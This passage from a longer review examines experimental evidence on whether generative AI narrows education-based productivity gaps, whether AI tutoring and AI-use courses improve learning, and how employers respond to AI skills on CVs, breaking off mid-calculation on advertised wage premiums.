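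In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to measure the productivity gap between more and less educated people. They tested 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 in Argentina between September and November 2025. The less educated group (520 people) had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any further course. The more educated group (654 people) had completed more than half of a university or other postsecondary course, and about 71% of them had finished it.

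Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store, along with a report containing text, a figure and a table. Participants had to answer three questions about the cause of the problem and propose a solution, and could earn gift cards worth up to about $18 for good work. The platform randomly selected 562 of them to receive a short tutorial and an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant already had the report, but participants still had to tell it what they wanted.

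Another AI model marked each reply ten times, with content counting for two-thirds of the score and writing for one-third. Two economics students also marked a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their marks closely matched the model's. The table gives average scores in standard deviations (SD), with the less educated group's average without AI counting as zero on each test:

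| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Email, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Later questions, after working without AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Later questions, after working with AI | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

AI raised the less educated group's email score by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between the groups. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The share who found the root cause of the problem rose from about 50% to 84% in the less educated group and from 65% to 88% in the more educated group.

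Little of this pattern probably comes from the test being so easy with AI that everyone was pushed up to full marks. Among participants with AI, only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored in the top band.

The chat records help explain why the gap shrank but did not close. Users in both groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the task's components. The more educated users gave more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem, while the less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text into their reply in full. Pasted answers were often good on this task, so people could get most of the benefit without much skill.

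Right after the email, everyone had to explain the root cause of the same problem to the boss and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report, all without AI. Less educated people who had had access to the assistant did slightly better than those who had not. The more educated group's gain of 0.071 SD could easily be due to chance. Having AI therefore did not leave either group worse off on average, but most of the less educated group's advantage from it disappeared when they worked without it. The questions tested how well people understood a problem they had just worked on, not whether they could solve a new one.

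Cruces and colleagues also grouped the people with access to AI by how much of the task they asked it to help with, and by whether they spent more or less time than was typical. Among those who asked for a lot of help, the faster people wrote emails as good as those of the slower ones (1.97 and 1.88 SD). But on the later questions, the faster people scored only 0.07 SD, compared with 0.73 SD for the slower ones. If Carl pasted in a good report without reading it closely, he might satisfy his manager at first but struggle to answer her questions about it.

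This part of the study does not prove that effort caused the better answers. People chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may have been more conscientious or more interested in the problem. The difference remained after adjusting for education, age, sex, employment and work experience, but those factors do not measure conscientiousness.

Models much stronger than GPT-4.1 are now available, and they may also change the main result. If one of them could solve the whole problem from a single vague request, the remaining gap on this task might disappear. But people would then use AI for longer and harder work, where the results may depend more on setting it up well and noticing what has gone wrong. Cruces and colleagues warn that the levelling effect could weaken or reverse as AI improves.

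### When stronger users gain more

An earlier study, *When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024), found no levelling effect. Roldán-Monés organised a debating competition for 142 students at two Spanish universities in spring 2023. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half of the students got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use ChatGPT to prepare for the later rounds, while the others could use the rest of the internet. The students argued one-on-one about policies such as rent control, and three judges who did not know about the experiment scored a recording of each debate.

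Students with ChatGPT scored 2.2% higher on average than those without it, which could be due to chance. But among students who had scored in the top half in the first round, those with ChatGPT did 5.2% better, a difference of 0.47 SD. In the bottom half it made no difference. Similarly, students with merit scholarships gained 12%, while the rest showed no clear gain. ChatGPT helped weaker students present their position more clearly, but it didn't help them choose better arguments or rebut their opponents.

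Roldán-Monés argues that weaker performers can catch up when they can copy an answer from the AI, as in most written tasks. But in a live debate, a student has to decide which of the prepared points answers what the opponent just said. The debate experiment was small, and the students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models. A better model would have given everyone better arguments, but students would still have had to use them under pressure.

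*Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) describes an experiment in which Otis and colleagues tested AI on open-ended business problems with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some of the owners got access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp and could ask it about anything. The average effect was zero, but owners whose businesses had been doing well increased their revenue by more than 15%, while those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse. The quality of the advice was similar, but the struggling owners had asked about harder, vaguer problems, for which the adviser's suggestions were less practical.

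Evidence on software developers is mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Daniotti and colleagues of more than 160,000 developers, in which experienced developers had most of the productivity gains and there was little sign that beginners benefited. They also cite three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which the less experienced gained more. In the experiments, researchers decided who got an AI assistant, whereas Daniotti and colleagues studied what developers did in practice, so differences in how people chose to use AI may explain part of the difference in results. Imas mentions an evaluation at Google in which experienced developers also gained more, probably because it takes experience to check AI-written code and fit it into a larger program.

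AI seems to help weaker performers most when someone else has defined the task and the tool's answer is good enough to hand in. In the Argentine email task, the boss had written the questions, the assistant had the report, and 64% of the people who used the assistant submitted a full copy of its text. Stronger performers gain more when users have to choose the problem, judge the advice or respond to someone who argues back. Hannah's written replies to routine complaints are the first kind of work, and calming an angry customer on the phone is closer to the second.

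But stronger performers are not always more educated. The debaters were all university students, and the other studies compared people by business results or experience. Carl has nineteen years of experience in deciding which deliveries to move when a lorry breaks down, and Hannah has none, so AI might widen his lead over her on that task.

### Combining adoption with gains

Imas argues that experiments show how much AI could help people if they faced no obstacles to using it. Researchers usually define the task, explain the tool and give people time to try it, which most workplaces don't do. In a study of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, only about half had begun using AI coding tools 18 months after their firms bought them.

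A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It applies the American adoption rates to the Argentine gains and assumes that people who don't use AI gain nothing:

graduates' average gain: 58.7% × 0.834 = 0.490 SD

non-graduates' average gain: 22.9% × 1.242 = 0.284 SD

A non-graduate who uses AI gains about half as much again as a graduate who does. But so many more graduates use it that their average gain is larger, and the gap between the groups grows:

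new gap = 0.548 + (58.7% × 0.834) − (22.9% × 1.242) = 0.753 SD

Changing the adoption rates while keeping the same gains per person can reverse the result:

| Graduates using AI | Non-graduates using AI | Gap in performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.548 SD |
| 58.7% | 22.9% | 0.753 SD |
| 58.7% | about 39% | 0.548 SD |
| 100% | 100% | about 0.14 SD |

With these gains, the gap shrinks only if non-graduates adopt AI at more than about two-thirds of the rate of graduates (0.834 / 1.242 = 0.67). In the American surveys above, their adoption rate was between 36% and 61% of the graduate rate, so the gap grows whichever survey one uses. With the 2024 rates of 40% for graduates and 20% for non-graduates, for example, it would be 0.633 SD.

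This is an illustration, not an estimate of inequality in any country. It combines American and Argentine data, and groups American degree holders with Argentines who had completed more than half of a course. The New York Fed also counted any use of AI at work in a year, from a single search to several hours a day. The Argentine figures cover only one task, which suits AI well, and many people without degrees never have to write such an email.

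The Argentine gains are also averages for everyone who had access to the assistant, including the 16% who did not use it, and some people in the comparison group probably used AI against the rules. The difference in AI use between people with and without access was 70 percentage points in the less educated group and 71 in the more educated group. Dividing each group's gain by this difference adjusts for both problems and gives gains per user of about 1.77 SD and 1.17 SD. The gap at current adoption rates would then be about 0.83 SD, but non-graduates would still need an adoption rate of about 39% to stop it from growing.

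The Danish earnings records also suggest that better emails don't necessarily mean better pay. In most workplaces, people with different levels of education do different tasks. Lichtinger gives the example of a law firm, where junior lawyers draft memos while partners manage clients and decide on strategy. AI could help the weakest memo writers most and still widen the gap in the firm, if it makes the partners more productive or lets the firm hire fewer juniors.

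### What would settle the question

Some of the missing evidence would take little work to produce, because the Real-Time Population Survey already records workers' education, their tasks and whether they use AI for each one. Publishing adoption rates by education for the same tasks in each survey wave would show how much of graduates' lead in AI use comes from their jobs and whether that lead is shrinking.

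Measuring gains in ordinary work would take a larger experiment. Researchers could work with insurers, retailers and public offices that employ people with and without degrees in similar jobs, and give a random half of the staff a current AI model. Everyone would spend part of the week on the same set tasks and the rest on their normal work, where those with AI would decide when to use it. The researchers would record how often they did, and experts would mark the results without knowing who had produced them. The researchers would repeat the tests each time a much better model came out.

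If non-graduates gained more on the set tasks but less in their normal work, the next step would be to check whether they used AI less often, used it for less suitable problems, or had fewer tasks it could help with. More encouragement might get them to use AI more often, but people who pick unsuitable problems would need advice on what to use it for. Neither would help much if their jobs offered few uses for AI.

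Even this experiment would miss people who lose a job or get a better one because of AI. Lichtinger describes a model, developed with Seyed Hosseini, in which the productivity gains from AI tend to widen wage differences, while lower barriers to skilled occupations tend to narrow them. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow hiring, pay and changes of occupation for several years, including among people who were out of work when the study began. If AI let Carl move into a better-paid job that used to require a degree, the data would show it.

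## Whether being taught adds anything to having access

Getting more people without degrees to use AI would narrow the gap only if they got good results from it. Supporters of university courses argue that this takes teaching. Most students and many workers can already use a free chatbot, so the value of a course is only what it adds to that access.

Studies of this question measure three different outcomes. Hannah's letter to a customer may be better because a chatbot drafted it. She may know more about insurance because a chatbot explained it to her, which would show when she has to answer a customer's phone call without help. Or she may have become better at using AI, so that she can get a usable draft from an unfamiliar tool and catch its mistakes. A course can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

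Most of the experiments also use AI to teach another subject, such as biology or econometrics, and test whether students learn it better with AI's help. Only a few test whether students get better at using AI.

### What students keep when the AI is off

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes measured both the work students handed in and what they remembered. In spring 2025 they gave 211 Middlebury undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay on the topic. They chose at random who could use AI, and proctors watched for cheating. Everyone then took a test, and a week later took another test and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

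Students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second. Their first essays were 0.34 SD better, which could reflect ChatGPT's writing, but their unaided essays a week later were 0.24 SD better. Test scores rose mostly in the middle of the range and changed little among the weakest and strongest students. The results after a week are less certain, since differences that large would arise by chance 7% or 8% of the time if AI had no effect. Students with AI also broke the rules more often during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of their advantage on it.

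A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the users by what they had asked for. The table shows how far each group scored above or below the students without AI, in SD:

| | AI explained the material | AI did both | AI wrote for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.50 |
| Unaided essay, a week later | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Unaided test, same day | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
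| Unaided test, a week later | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.24 |

Students who had AI write for them handed in by far the best essays, and a week later their advantage was gone. But this group was only about seven people, or 9% of the users. They also chose to use AI that way, and may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

People who haven't tried learning with AI may expect too much of it. Students who had worked without it thought it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated a gain of 3.0 points, close to the real effect of 3.9.

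Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested whether teachers should hold AI back until students have done some work themselves. Among 334 university students preparing for an exam, access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read on their own first.

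### Two trials of AI tutors with opposite results

Two large trials tested AI over a whole term in ordinary courses, and they came out in opposite directions.

The University of Maryland had built an AI assistant for its courses. Its provost wanted a trial before giving the tool to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). In autumn 2025, 15 of 30 instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their courses (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from English to biology. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

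Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, with weaker evidence that it wasn't due to chance. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions (0.90 SD less among sections of the same course). The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others. If that estimate is right, the tool widened the gap between these groups, which supporters of campus-wide AI hope to close.

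But hardly anyone used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40% of those did so for a single session. Suppose it had no effect on anyone else. Each user's grade would then have had to fall by an average of

0.29 SD / 0.15 = 1.9 SD

That drop would move a typical student to about the bottom 3% of the class, and it is very hard to believe that a chatbot many users tried once caused it. The chatbot could have done harm indirectly, for example if students took its arrival as permission to rely on ChatGPT. Chance is also a real possibility with so few instructors, since a couple of strict markers in one group would lower its grades.

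The assistant did little tutoring in any case. Instructors could set it to guide students towards an answer, but only two had that setting on at the end of term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

Teachers had to do more in the other trial. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited instructors of 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and data analysis, with 7,200 students. Before classes were randomly assigned, each instructor had to propose a use of AI designed for that class. Just allowing ChatGPT on homework did not count. About half the classes, chosen at random, introduced their designs immediately, and the rest waited a term. Instructors built coaches that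 asked questions instead of giving answers, role-plays with simulated clients, and tutors for exam practice.

Compared with earlier terms, exam scores rose by 0.32 SD more in classes that used AI than in classes still waiting to use it. When each class counted equally, the difference was 0.26 SD, with a wide uncertainty range of about 0.02 to 0.51 SD. Li and colleagues counted only supervised exams at which students could not use AI, so the gains should reflect knowledge. That rule makes sense, but they adopted it after the trial had begun, and it removed ten class-terms (one class in one term).

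Li and colleagues credit the better result to leaving the design to instructors. Maryland's instructors could adapt their tool too, but few changed the default setting. Li's instructors, by contrast, had a plan, technical help and regular meetings with colleagues. Li's explanation is plausible but untested, because neither trial randomly assigned classes to a generic or a designed tool. Li's trial was also too small to show which designs worked. Only five of its classes set out to improve students' understanding of AI itself, so the trial is mostly evidence about AI as a teaching aid.

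### Advice when everyone has the tool

To separate the effect of teaching from the effect of access, researchers have to give everyone the same tool and vary only the instruction. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, came close to this at a selective university in Chile. He built a chatbot on ten semesters of material from an econometrics course and gave every student who took the course in late 2025 access to it. He then ran two randomised trials, both by email.

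Before the midterm, a third of the students got messages encouraging them to use the chatbot. Among the 303 students in the analysis, the messages raised the share who had used it from 51% to about 62%, but had no clear effect on exam results (0.05 standard deviations).

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomized the students again and emailed about half of them advice on using the chatbot. The advice was to ask for step-by-step reasoning and check the answers, and the emails included prompts for generating practice questions and feedback. Among 289 students, those sent the advice scored 0.22 SD higher. Their pass rate was 12.8 percentage points above the comparison group's 65%, so some of the benefit went to students near the pass mark. The business students' exam had written and multiple-choice parts, and the advice raised their scores only on the written part.

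About 35% of the comparison group also saw the advice, roughly half of them through classmates. Allowing for this, Gallegos estimates that seeing the advice raised scores by 0.39 SD. The advice also got more people to use the chatbot, by about as much as the earlier encouragement had, but since encouragement alone had not raised midterm scores, the extra users probably don't explain the gain. It is harder to rule out an effect of the emails themselves, because the comparison group got none. Three messages before an exam that decides who can go on to a master's may have prompted students to study more, whatever the messages said about AI.

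Results from other trials are mostly similar. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that gave learners the same AI tool and randomly varied how they were steered to use it. Steering them towards explanations and away from ready-made answers raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, Franco and colleagues gave students written guidance. Those students pasted fewer exam-style questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam.

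Teaching students to use AI may change how they work without improving their results in the subject. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, by a University of Massachusetts Amherst economics instructor writing as rojasc, compares two sections of a course the instructor taught, with 57 students in all. One section was allowed to use AI and trained to use it, while the other had to work without AI and learned other study methods. Exam results and final grades were about the same. The section with AI participated more in class and reported spending less time on homework. With so few students, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, and it can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of being allowed to use AI.

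### Whether a course makes people better with AI

None of these exams measures whether Hannah could get a better draft out of a chatbot than she could before the course. The best evidence that this skill matters comes from Anand and Idan's study of 179 people, mostly engineering undergraduates at Texas A&M. The participants spent at least three hours a day for three days studying how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use any resources except AI. On the exam afterward, those with ChatGPT scored 56% on average and the others 48%.

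Students who had higher grades or already knew more about the subject gained no more from ChatGPT than other students did. Those who gained most were good at getting useful answers from it, filtering them and checking them. Beginners with this skill did especially well, while beginners without it gained much less, although they had the most to learn.

Anand and Idan also gave a random group of the beginners a one-off outline of which topics to study and in what order. This group scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for beginners who used ChatGPT unaided, and their scores varied less (an SD of 14 percentage points, compared with 22). The outline seemed to be most helpful to people who were poor at using AI. Another group studied for an extra hour a day instead and did not benefit. So Carl might get more from a one-page guide to his weekly report than from another hour alone with the chatbot.

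The average gain from the outline could still be due to chance. Twenty people dropped out of the group without AI and only nine from the group with it, so the groups may no longer have been comparable by the end. It is unclear how the skill was measured, because the paper describes it as self-rated in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another. The exam was also about AI, which may have favoured people who were already good with it. Anand and Idan recommend training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes to build the skill, but their experiment did not include any.

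Drydakis (2025), in *The Formation of AI Capital in Higher Education*, studied a 12-week university module on AI in business that ran four times in 2023 and 2024. The students were in their final year at university in England, and none were studying science or engineering. Drydakis devised a scale of AI knowledge, skills and capabilities, and the students scored higher on all three after the module than before it. Every group improved, but men, white students and those stronger in mathematics finished with the highest scores. Students who scored higher were also more likely to have a job six months after graduating.

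There was no random assignment, which weakens both results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students' scores rose from 40 to 60 during the module. Many people were trying ChatGPT for the first time in those two years, so similar students who never took the module might have gone from 40 to 52. The module would then have added 8 points, not 20. The module also covered programming and building models, so part of any gain may be in skills Hannah doesn't need for her job.

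The link with employment is even weaker evidence about the module's effect, because all the students compared had taken it. Those who ended with high scores may have been more able, more confident or better at mathematics, and any of these could have helped them find work.

Short courses have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a brief workshop at one school, after which pupils managed their use of a chatbot better on science problems. Among other things, the test checked whether they noticed when a request left out information the chatbot needed. But attendance depended on the school's timetable, and pupils took the test only two days after the workshop.

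Training had weaker results for people closer to Carl's position. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) reports on AI training for two groups of adults as part of a robotics programme. The first group had five people from the US Navy and eight recruited from community colleges, most with no more than a high school education. Trainees in both groups improved on quizzes about each unit, but their scores on a broader test of AI literacy did not clearly rise. They may have learned the lessons without getting better with AI in general, though a real improvement could easily go unnoticed in groups this small.

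Better measurement would help show whether teaching adds anything to access. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence on AI courses for teachers comes mostly from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They instead studied what 87 university educators did during and after an online course, using more than 17,000 messages from conversations with the 214 chatbots the educators built. Employer training, which did not predict AI use in Bick and colleagues' surveys, also needs to be studied through records of what people do.

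### What happens to grades

University records cover far more students than any experiment does. But students write essays and do projects at home, so the records mostly show how good their work is when AI is available.

Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, studied about 37,000 students at a leading Israeli university. They compared courses in which work that AI could help with, such as take-home exams, made up at least 40% of the grade with courses in which such work made up at most 10%. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the courses with more of this work rose by about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to grades in the other courses. The weakest students gained the most, and the chance of failing fell by 30%.

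This looks like the levelling effect, but grades are also meant to help employers judge what a graduate can do. If AI improves weak essays more than strong ones, a good mark is weaker evidence of the student's ability. Hausman and colleagues found that grades had bunched together and students' rankings had become less consistent.

Hausman and colleagues also examined whether early experience with AI builds skill. Students whose first-year courses gave them a chance to use AI scored about 0.9 points higher in similar courses the next year, but about 0.5 points lower in courses with little scope for AI. They see a trade-off between learning to use AI and learning the basics, but the loss is small enough to be chance once they adjust for the kind of course. The gain may partly reflect better AI tools, since students who started later also reached their second year later.

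*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of change at the University of Michigan. The study used 36,357 syllabi to work out how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work, and linked this to the records of 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025. Grades in the courses with the most unsupervised work, where students had the most opportunity to use AI, did not clearly rise relative to others. Any average effect was below 0.11 points on a four-point scale, less than half the step from a B− to a B. Students who arrived better prepared gained no more or less than the rest.

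Grades at Michigan also tracked students' pre-university test scores about as closely as they used to, even in the courses most open to AI. That is some reassurance for employers who rely on transcripts, but it doesn't prove that students learned as much as before. If stronger students are also better at using AI, they would stay at the top of the class even when AI did much of the work.

The two studies differ more in their interpretations than in their estimates. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues say that most of the differences between their estimates and the Israeli ones could be chance, and that effects this small don't amount to a collapse of grades as a signal. They also point out that the Israeli result is not statistically significant in the strictest comparisons. Their own estimates depend on whether the pandemic's effect on grades had worn off by the time ChatGPT came out.

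How teachers respond to AI may matter too. Michigan's instructors have been moving back towards exams and other supervised work since before ChatGPT, while the Israeli instructors had barely changed their courses. With supervised exams, grades still measure what students know unaided. To find out whether a graduate can use AI well, an employer would need a different test, in which students use AI under supervision and lose marks for errors they miss.

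### A trial with university, employer and self-taught groups

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to instruction in using AI, kept their access equal, and followed them into work. Gallegos randomly assigned instruction and kept access equal, but followed students only until the final exam. Drydakis followed students for six months after they graduated but had no comparison group. The trial at a European bank will test training on people already in work, but will measure only how many messages they send to AI tools.

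Researchers could fill the gap by adding a university course and an employer course to the self-teaching trial described earlier. They would recruit people with and without degrees who are about to start office jobs, such as Hannah's intake at the insurer, and give them all the same AI tool and the same message from their manager that they should use it. One group would take a 12-week module taught by a university, and another would take a course of the same length run by the employer. As in the earlier trial, a third group would practise alone in paid hours and a fourth would get only the tool. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a whole degree, so the trial would test only the AI module and not the rest of what a university offers.

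The three outcomes need separate tests. Besides the work tasks with planted errors, everyone would answer questions about the same kind of work without using AI, and do a new task with a tool none of them had used. They would do both straight after the training and again a year later. Payroll and tax records would show whether their pay, hours and jobs had changed.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups, by the usual statistical standard, each group needs about

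2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² = 1,568 people

or roughly 6,300 for all four. That would also be enough to detect whether the university course helped people with and without degrees differently, but only if the difference was at least 0.2 SD. Finding one of 0.1 SD would take about 25,000 people. The numbers would have to be higher still if whole offices were assigned together, which would be wise, because colleagues would otherwise share what they learned, as the Chilean students did.

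If the two taught groups did equally well and better than the people who practised alone, teaching would matter more than who provides it, and the gap would depend mainly on whom each channel reaches. The case for a university course would be strongest if its students did best with the unfamiliar tool a year later.

Universities could start sooner by choosing at random which departments introduce an AI module first. Linking the results to students' pay is feasible, since Hausman and colleagues are already connecting their student records to tax data.

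## Whether employers reward AI skills learned at university

A course could make a student better at using AI without raising their pay, because an employer has to notice the skill and have a reason to reward it.

### Why skill and pay can come apart

Suppose a course lets Hannah answer ten complaints an hour instead of eight. If most new graduates can do the same, the insurer she works for can replace her at the old salary, so it has little reason to give her a raise. Competition between insurers may then lower the price of policies. Email makes most office workers more productive, yet hardly anyone now earns extra for knowing how to use it. The same could happen with AI-use skills, and it would happen sooner if universities taught them to everyone.

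A course can also raise pay without teaching much. The economist Michael Spence explained how in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose a careful worker is worth $60,000 to an employer and a careless one $50,000, but employers can't tell them apart when hiring. Passing an AI module takes effort that careful students value at $2,000 and careless students at $12,000. If employers pay $10,000 more to people who passed, only careful students will take the module. Employers will then be right to pay more, even if nobody learned anything. But if a chatbot can do the coursework and the careless students' cost falls to $3,000, they will take the module too, and employers will no longer be able to use it to tell the two groups apart.

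The difference matters for people like Carl. If the module makes people more productive, there is more output to share. If it only shows employers who was already careful, the graduates it helps take jobs from others, including careful people who had no such module to put on their CVs.

### Three hiring experiments

Three experiments have tested how employers respond to AI skills on a CV. Two sent applications to real employers: *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills* (Firpo, Niemann and Danilov, 2025) and *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects* (Drydakis, 2024). *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) asked recruiters to choose between invented candidates.

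| Experiment | Country and date | Size | How the CV showed AI skills | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firpo and colleagues | UK, 2021 | 1,185 applications | Advanced AI qualifications | No clear effect overall |
| Drydakis | England, August to December 2022 | 2,676 applications to 1,338 firms | University module on AI in business | Interviews for 52% with the module, 30% without |
| Stephany and colleagues | Mainly UK and US, August to September 2025 | 1,725 recruiters, 22,195 pairs of CVs | Self-declared skill or a certificate | 8 to 15 points more likely to get an interview |

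Firpo and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs in finance, human resources, marketing, IT, engineering and logistics. They chose at random which vacancies got a CV with AI qualifications. Employers had not asked for these qualifications in their advertisements. A blog post about the study, *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), describes two exceptions to the overall result. In marketing, 16% of applications with AI qualifications led to an interview, compared with 7% of those without. In engineering, 20% got some kind of positive reply, compared with 8%.

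According to the post, these exceptions are weak evidence. With six kinds of job and two measures of success, there were twelve chances to find a difference. If the twelve were independent and AI qualifications had no effect on any of them, the probability of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. But the overall result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If 7% of ordinary applications lead to an interview, as in marketing, a study of this size could easily miss an effect smaller than about 4 percentage points.

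Drydakis found that taking a university module on AI had a very large effect on how employers responded to job applicants. Four real economics students from one English university, two men and two women, applied for entry-level business jobs. One man and one woman had taken a module on AI in business, and the other two had taken an ordinary business module. All four had the same class of degree and listed no paid work experience. Each firm received applications from either the two men or the two women.

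The students with the AI module also got interviews for jobs with advertised wages about 10.5% higher. This wage difference reflects which employers replied, not what any one employer would have paid each student. Most of the advantage in interviews came from firms with more than 250 employees. In smaller firms, the advantage was about 11 percentage points for the men and 6 for the women, and in large firms it was about 36 points greater.

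This design is weak because the AI module always belonged to the same two applicants. If they had more appealing names or better-written letters, any advantage this gave them would look like an effect of the module. Drydakis had asked 85 managers to rate the applications beforehand, and they scored those with and without the module about equally for business skills, analytical skills and overall quality. That makes a hidden difference in quality less likely, but it also makes the strong response from real employers harder to explain.

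In work funded by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, Stephany and colleagues showed recruiters two CVs side by side and asked which candidate they would invite. Each recruiter was hiring an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer. AI skills helped software engineers most and graphic designers least. Among recruiters who mentioned AI when explaining their choices, 44% of those hiring designers were negative about it, compared with 25% of those hiring office assistants. Recruiters who used AI at least weekly favoured candidates with AI skills much more than those who rarely used it.

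### What could reconcile the results

AI skills probably matter more to employers now than in 2021, but timing alone can't explain why the studies' results differ. The largest effect came from the middle study, which was almost over when ChatGPT appeared. The studies also tested different skills. The CVs in the 2025 experiment listed tools suited to each job, such as AI-powered scheduling for an office assistant, whereas a finance department in 2021 may have had no use for an advanced AI qualification.

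How employers compared the candidates may matter more. Firpo and colleagues sent one CV to each vacancy, where it competed with all the other applications. Employers in Drydakis's study received two very similar applications from the same university, and recruiters in Stephany and colleagues' study had to choose between two candidates. When candidates differ little, even a slight preference for AI skills can determine who is chosen. Among 100 applications, the same preference might move an applicant from 40th place to 35th, which would not lead to an interview if the employer sees only the top ten.

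Recruiters also risk nothing by choosing an invented candidate. In a survey by Firpo and colleagues, over 700 professionals with hiring experience noticed the AI qualifications and took them as a sign of better technical skills but slightly worse social skills. Yet real employers had not offered clearly more interviews to applicants with those qualifications. The 2025 experiment is therefore the best guide to what recruiters now think of AI skills, but it probably overstates how many more interviews Hannah would get.

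### Age, education and the value of a certificate

In some pairs, Stephany and colleagues gave one candidate a disadvantage. A candidate aged about 60 competed with one aged about 32. A candidate with a two-year associate's degree might compete with one who had a bachelor's degree. For the office job, the less educated candidate had a high school diploma and a vocational certificate.

When the older candidate had no AI skills, recruiters chose them 30% of the time for graphic design, 35% for office work and 38% for software engineering. The table shows how AI skills changed the odds, meaning the chance that recruiters picked a candidate divided by the chance that they didn't. A figure of 2 means that AI skills doubled the odds.

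| Candidate | Self-declared | LinkedIn certificate | Company certificate | University certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, office assistant | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Older, graphic designer | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Older, software engineer | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Less educated, office assistant | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Less educated, graphic designer | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Less educated, software engineer | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

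An older office assistant starts with a 35% chance, or odds of 0.54. A university certificate multiplies these odds by 1.9, to about 1.03, which is a 51% chance and cancels the disadvantage of age. The same certificate raises an older graphic designer's chance only from 30% to about 41%.

For less educated office assistants, a university certificate raised the chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points. Stephany and colleagues conclude that the certificate can partly make up for a missing bachelor's degree, and that it helped significantly more than a self-declared skill. Their estimates support the first conclusion better than the second. On the logarithmic scale they used, the effects were 1.02 for the certificate and 0.93 for the self-declared skill, each with a standard error of 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance. For a candidate who started with a 40% chance of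 an interview, the certificate would raise it to 65% and the self-declared skill to 63%.

Across all six groups, a self-declared AI skill helped candidates about as much as a university certificate, though for software engineers it seemed to help more. But the CVs that listed a self-declared skill also described using AI in earlier jobs, so employers had more than the claim to go on. The university certificate was for a short online course, such as one from Oxford, rather than a module within a degree. The candidates' degrees came from mid-ranking universities, so the experiment can't show whether AI skills are worth more with a degree from a prestigious one.

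These results suggest that Carl might improve his chances of getting an office job by taking such an online course or by writing on his CV that he produces a weekly report with AI. But the experiment compared candidates who had AI skills with rivals who had none. If Hannah applies for the same job and lists her AI skills, Carl may lose much of his advantage.

### Why advertised wage premiums mislead

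Stephany and colleagues cite research by Bone and others which found that jobs requiring AI skills advertise wages about 20% higher than comparable jobs. This figure compares different jobs, not the same person's pay before and after a course, so it doesn't show that learning AI raises pay by 20%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that top firms pay $80,000 for a certain job and ordinary firms pay $50,000, whether or not they ask for AI skills. Top firms place 60% of the advertisements that ask for AI skills and 20% of the others. The average wages are:

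with AI skills: 0.6 × $80,000 + 0.4 × $50,000 = $68,000

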